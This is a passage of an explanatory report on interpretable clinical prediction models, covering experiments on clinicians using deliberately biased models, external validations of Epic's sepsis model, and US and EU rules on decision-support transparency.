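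Visible coefficients can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model and seeing where it would fail. They had time and were looking for a fault, while their participants were trying to price one apartment after another. The pneumonia team likewise inspected its rules before any doctor used them. The experiments are therefore evidence against relying on busy users to catch a readable model's errors, but not against having developers read the model first.

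The participants were not experts, and the researchers say that trees, other users or medical tasks might give different results. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested instead whether people could tell which model was more accurate. People did best with explanations from ridge regression, the simplest method in the experiment. The number of features shown made no detectable difference, so people may find a small model's output easier to predict but its accuracy no easier to judge.

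### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to assess nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included laboratory results and chest X-rays, and the clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no help with two cases and saw a model's predictions for six. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

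Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat map recovered 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it may have had no effect or may have undone more than half of the damage. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. This bias was visible in its heat maps, which highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

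The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one. On the central estimates, clinicians who saw only predictions would be worse off overall if the model behaved like the biased version in more than about a fifth of cases (2.9 / 14.2). For clinicians who also saw heat maps, the threshold would be about a third (4.4 / 13.5). Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide.

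A heat map is a post hoc explanation of an opaque model, so the result does not apply directly to the four model families. A points score with the same bias would show a large number of points next to "aged 80 or over", which is much easier to read than a heat map highlighting the collarbone. Clinicians might still accept the score, because pneumonia is more common in old people and only the number of points would be wrong.

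Other experiments with clinicians reading images give little reason to expect heat maps to help much. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the explanation added, and the last increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in that order, practice or a second look could explain part of even the first gain.

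### When an explanation only persuades

Explanations made people more accurate in a 2024 experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would therefore have raised their accuracy.

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. Doctors working alone get 60 of those 80 right, along with 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong, for a total of 70. The doctors are then shown an explanation that contains no information but persuades them to accept the model's diagnosis in half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. They correct 10 mistakes and make 5 new ones, so their total rises to 75. A study limited to the 80 correct predictions would find 10 gains and no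 losses, although the doctors had become worse at detecting the model's errors.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a way to check for this. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first on their own, then with a model's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. In 10 cases, the researchers randomly shuffled the explanation so that it credited the wrong findings, without telling the clinicians. If a shuffled explanation helps as much as a genuine one, the genuine one works by persuasion. With 10 cases, the test can detect only a large difference between the two.

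Ratings are even weaker evidence. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists looked at three patients' cases with four kinds of explanation. They gave the highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP chart of the most influential predictors across all patients, which does not explain any one patient's risk. Another kind used sentences, such as one stating that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the risk by 15%. A doctor could take that as treatment advice, which is the same mistake as reading a coefficient as a cause.

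### Which families have been tested

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether clinicians catch the errors of a points score, a tree or an additive model. Earlier work also has large gaps. The last column of the table covers trials of particular tools in real hospitals.

| Family | Understanding | Trust | Detecting errors | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | No test found | No test found | No test found | Leeds program |
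| Logistic regression | Working out predictions by hand | Laypeople, with linear regression | Laypeople, with linear regression | ACI-TIPI |
| Classification trees | Students and data analysts | No test found | No test found | Goldman, Ottawa and PECARN rules |
| Fuzzy rule systems | No test found | No test found | No test found | Insulin programs only |

The hospital trials mostly did not test readability. ACI-TIPI would have given doctors the same kind of printout if a neural network had calculated the probability. The Leeds program also gave doctors diagnoses, and the trials did not examine whether anyone followed the multiplication behind them. Physicians apply the Ottawa rules themselves, however, so they have to understand them at least well enough to do that.

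The gap matters most for fuzzy systems, because their supporters claim that rules in words are easier for clinicians to follow. Capitoli and colleagues compared the accuracy of the same tree with sharp and with fuzzy limits. A suitable experiment would give clinicians both versions and ask them to predict the output for new patients. Clinicians might well do worse with the fuzzy version, since blending several rules is hard to do mentally.

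### What clinicians ask for

In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), researchers showed a group of experts several models of heart-attack risk. The clinicians were more interested in how well the models performed overall and whether regulators had approved them than in technical details. They thought LIME charts would take too long to interpret on a busy ward, and found simplified examples of what would have changed the prediction easier.

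Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output and how it fitted into their work. They learned what a system was good for partly by experimenting with it. They largely left it to institutions to decide whether a system deserved trust, but said they had little legal or organizational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. The sample is too small to represent either profession, and what clinicians say they need may differ from what would improve their decisions.

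Since 2023 Singapore General Hospital has routinely used CARES-ML, a machine-learning model in the electronic record that predicts death within 30 days of an operation and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai and Lum, 2026) reports 27 interviews with nurses and clinicians who had used it before operations. They considered it promising for ambiguous cases but thought it added little in routine ones, and some treated it as a procedural step. They could not see clearly what information went into the model, and they knew of little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. It was also unclear what they should do when the risk was high, or who was responsible for doing it.

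A points score would have solved the problem of hidden inputs because its predictors are printed on the page, but it would not have told a nurse whom to call about a high-risk patient. The Ottawa rules end in an instruction, but a hospital can just as easily add one to an opaque model by choosing a threshold and an action. Interviewees also mentioned a fragmented screen layout and uneven training, which would hinder any of the four model families as much as they hindered CARES-ML.

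## How far these models have entered care and what regulators ask

CARES-ML reached routine use, which few published prediction models do. In 2015 George Siontis and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* on 127 newly proposed risk models. Only 32 (25%) had any external validation, and 22 (17%) had been validated by researchers who had not helped build the model. The AUC was typically 0.05 lower in external validation than in the original study. Impact studies are even rarer. In 2014 Claire Keogh and colleagues counted 434 prediction rules for primary care and found impact studies for only 12.

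Hospitals nevertheless use predictive models widely, because the models often come with other software. In *Health Affairs* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record, and only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients. In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, according to federal figures. A supplier can therefore put a model into hundreds of hospitals at once, even if a better-tested model published in a journal may not be used in any.

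Such surveys count logistic regression and neural networks together, so they give no figures for the four families. Publication counts are a poor substitute. Of the 20 papers on interpretable decision support that Xu and colleagues reviewed, three used logistic regression, two used trees, two used fuzzy logic and two used Bayesian methods. By this count the families look almost equally popular, but their use in hospitals is very uneven.

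### Calculators, rules and built-in software

The table gives well-known examples of how each family reaches clinicians.

| Family | Scores and calculators | Rules clinicians learn | Software in health records | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Heart disease, birth after a caesarean | Short scores such as 2HELPS2B | First Epic sepsis model | ACI-TIPI in ECG machines |
| Classification trees | – | Ottawa and PECARN rules | PECARN recommendations | – |
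| Naive Bayes | – | – | Early hospital systems such as HELP | – |
| Fuzzy rule systems | – | – | MONI in Vienna | Insulin dosing |

Most risk calculators in guidelines use regression or related models. England's national guideline on cardiovascular disease recommends that doctors estimate ten-year risk with QRISK3 and discuss statins with patients whose risk is 10% or more. QRISK3 is a Cox model with too many terms to add up by hand, so family doctors' software does the calculation. A treatment threshold like this means little unless the model's probabilities are calibrated.

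Trees have done best as short yes-or-no rules that clinicians can remember.

Naive Bayes is rare today, probably because logistic regression handles overlapping findings better. Naive Bayes has an advantage in small samples, but this matters little to a guideline committee with records of a million people. The Leeds program was also slow to use and needed local data. Bayes' theorem itself is still used every day, since medical students learn to revise a probability with the likelihood ratio of a single test.

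Fuzzy systems are laborious to build, and they output a degree rather than a calibrated probability that a doctor could compare with a 10% threshold. The lack of a probability does not matter for the exceptions in the table, because neither MONI nor an insulin program has to give a doctor the probability of a disease.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff before the damage is obvious. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes.

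The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that its coefficients were static, so the same weights applied everywhere. Epic did not publish the formula, which made the model a black box by Rudin's definition. A nurse who saw a score of 8 could not recalculate it, and outside researchers could not check the weights, although the calculation was the same kind as the chest pain score that fits on an index card.

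Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers.

At Michigan's threshold, a score of 6 or more, the model would have produced an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of these alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it detected. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of cases) who had not received timely antibiotics.

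*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC in later external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the poor performance. The developers had used outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria, the model did not transfer well between hospitals, and it used antibiotics as a predictor. Using antibiotics as a predictor is a form of target leakage, because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection.

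Publishing the formula might well have exposed this fault, because a clinician who saw antibiotics in the list of predictors could have objected, as the pneumonia team did to the weight for asthma. But nobody could have worked out from the coefficients that the AUC among a hospital's own patients would be 0.63. That required comparing the scores with what happened to the patients, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone published such a comparison.

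Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are opaque, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, immediately after each switched to it. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
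|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at the threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site and every threshold. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture.

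Epic also changed the definition of the outcome, addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and added local retraining. Any of these could account for the gain, so this is weak evidence that boosted trees predict sepsis better than regression. A logistic regression with the same changes might have done nearly as well, as regressions did in most of the comparisons on tabular clinical data.

The alerts may have affected the comparison too. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and staff saw alerts only from the second version. If an alert prompted those steps, it helped create the outcome the model had predicted. The effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate at each site stayed close to its earlier level.

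The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the sickest patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and they excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 0.60 × 0.699 = 42% of the cases there. An alert could hardly have come early enough to help many of these patients, but their exclusion matters to a hospital that hopes to catch most of its sepsis cases.

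False alarms remain a burden. Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of these, along with some 160 patients without sepsis. At MetroHealth, it would flag 11 of 18 cases and raise about 40 false alarms. Hospitals also cannot copy each other's thresholds. The score that catches 60% of cases is 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan, so Emory's setting would miss many more of Michigan's cases. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model locally and to silence repeated alerts about the same patient for a period such as eight hours.

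By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support in section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act. Software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

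- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal, or a pattern from an instrument that acquires signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the purpose of independent review, which is that the professional should not "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when deciding about an individual patient. Software that fails a condition is still legal but counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before it can be sold, depending on its risk.

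The rule on signals and images applies however interpretable a model is. ACI-TIPI's formula fits on half a page, but software that reads a heart tracing is analysing a signal, so it would presumably not qualify for the exemption.

The condition on independent review comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document from the FDA, explains how the agency applies the conditions. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued just over three weeks earlier. The guidance describes the agency's thinking and, unlike a statute, does not bind developers.

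According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These recommendations do not require a model whose calculation a doctor can follow. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance avoids language about particular kinds of model, and that the agency applies the same test to statistical models, rule engines and generative AI.

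A points score with published weights should pass this test easily, since the points are the basis of the recommendation. A logistic regression with undisclosed inputs could fail it. Boosted trees with good documentation might pass, but the documentation probably does not give a doctor the basis of a recommendation. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis, and the doctor reads that the developers trained it on 400,000 patients and that its AUC was 0.84. Those facts are grounds for trusting the model in general, but the doctor cannot use them to check why this patient's risk is 30% and not 5%.

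A busy nurse may have no time to review the basis for a sepsis alert. The FDA's 2022 guidance automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 text drops most of that language but keeps it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The FDA now also considers the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It is therefore hard to predict how the FDA will treat a particular sepsis alert.

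### The vanishing model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software under a separate set of federal rules. Hospitals need certified products to take part fully in Medicare's programmes. Over 96% of American hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

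Since the end of 2024, the HTI-1 rule has required developers to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply as part of certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the items: who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data it was trained and tested on, and whether it uses certain data on demographics or social circumstances. The rule also covers validation, performance and plans for monitoring. This set of information is often called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

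Mintz quotes the rule's definition of a predictive tool, which covers any algorithm or model that derives relationships from training data, regardless of how readable it is. This includes logistic regression and trees grown by CART. It would not include a fuzzy system whose rules experts wrote, unless someone tuned it on patient data.

A model card would have helped a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model. The buyer could have asked how the developers defined sepsis and where they had tested the model. But the card need not include the coefficients, so a developer could comply fully and still keep the formula secret. Disclosing that a model uses race would be more directly useful, since critics of the childbirth calculator needed only that fact and the size of the weight given to race.

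ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final HTI-5 rule, presents the change as part of a broader effort to reduce the burden on developers. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the revisions delete the model card and the duty to manage a predictive tool's risks, including checks for performance drift over time. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards alone cost.

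The rule appeared in the *Federal Register* on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of early December 2026, the model-card requirement therefore remains in force for three more weeks.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that FDA rules and the federal rule against discrimination in health care already cover the safety of algorithms. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside.

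ONC's observation about clinicians is plausible, but it is a weak reason for abolishing the cards, because a committee can read a card once for every doctor in the hospital. The reference to the FDA also leaves a gap, because decision support that meets the Cures Act conditions is exempt from device review. For those tools, Nonalgorithmic describes the discrimination rule as the only federal protection left. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 items in their contracts. A large hospital system may get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably has nobody to do its own validation.

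### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device before sale. The EU's device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. They must supply instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where relevant, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so an opaque model with thorough instructions can comply.

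Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A tree or a points score makes much of this easier for a doctor, who can see which finding produced the result. The developer of an opaque model has to support oversight through training, warnings and screen design. The power to overrule a model is of little use to someone who cannot tell when it is wrong, as happened with clinicians who used the deliberately biased pneumonia model.

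These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. For high-risk systems outside such products, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists obligations for 2 December 2026, but these concern newly prohibited practices and the labelling of synthetic text, images and sound, not clinical predictions.

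The duties could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that medical devices keep their high-risk status under the amendment, but that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for them.

Patients have a right to an explanation only in limited cases. Article 86 gives it to people significantly harmed by a decision that relied on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes software for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. Xu and colleagues also cite the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That right mainly concerns decisions software makes by itself, so it has little force where a doctor makes the final choice.

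It is unclear whether the Act covers all four families. Its definition of AI depends on whether software infers its outputs, not on whether people can read it. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines count early medical expert systems, probably including CADIAG-2, as AI because they reason from encoded knowledge. The guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression. A developer could therefore face more duties for a fuzzy system with rules in plain words than for a regression with a secret formula, although device law would still apply to both.
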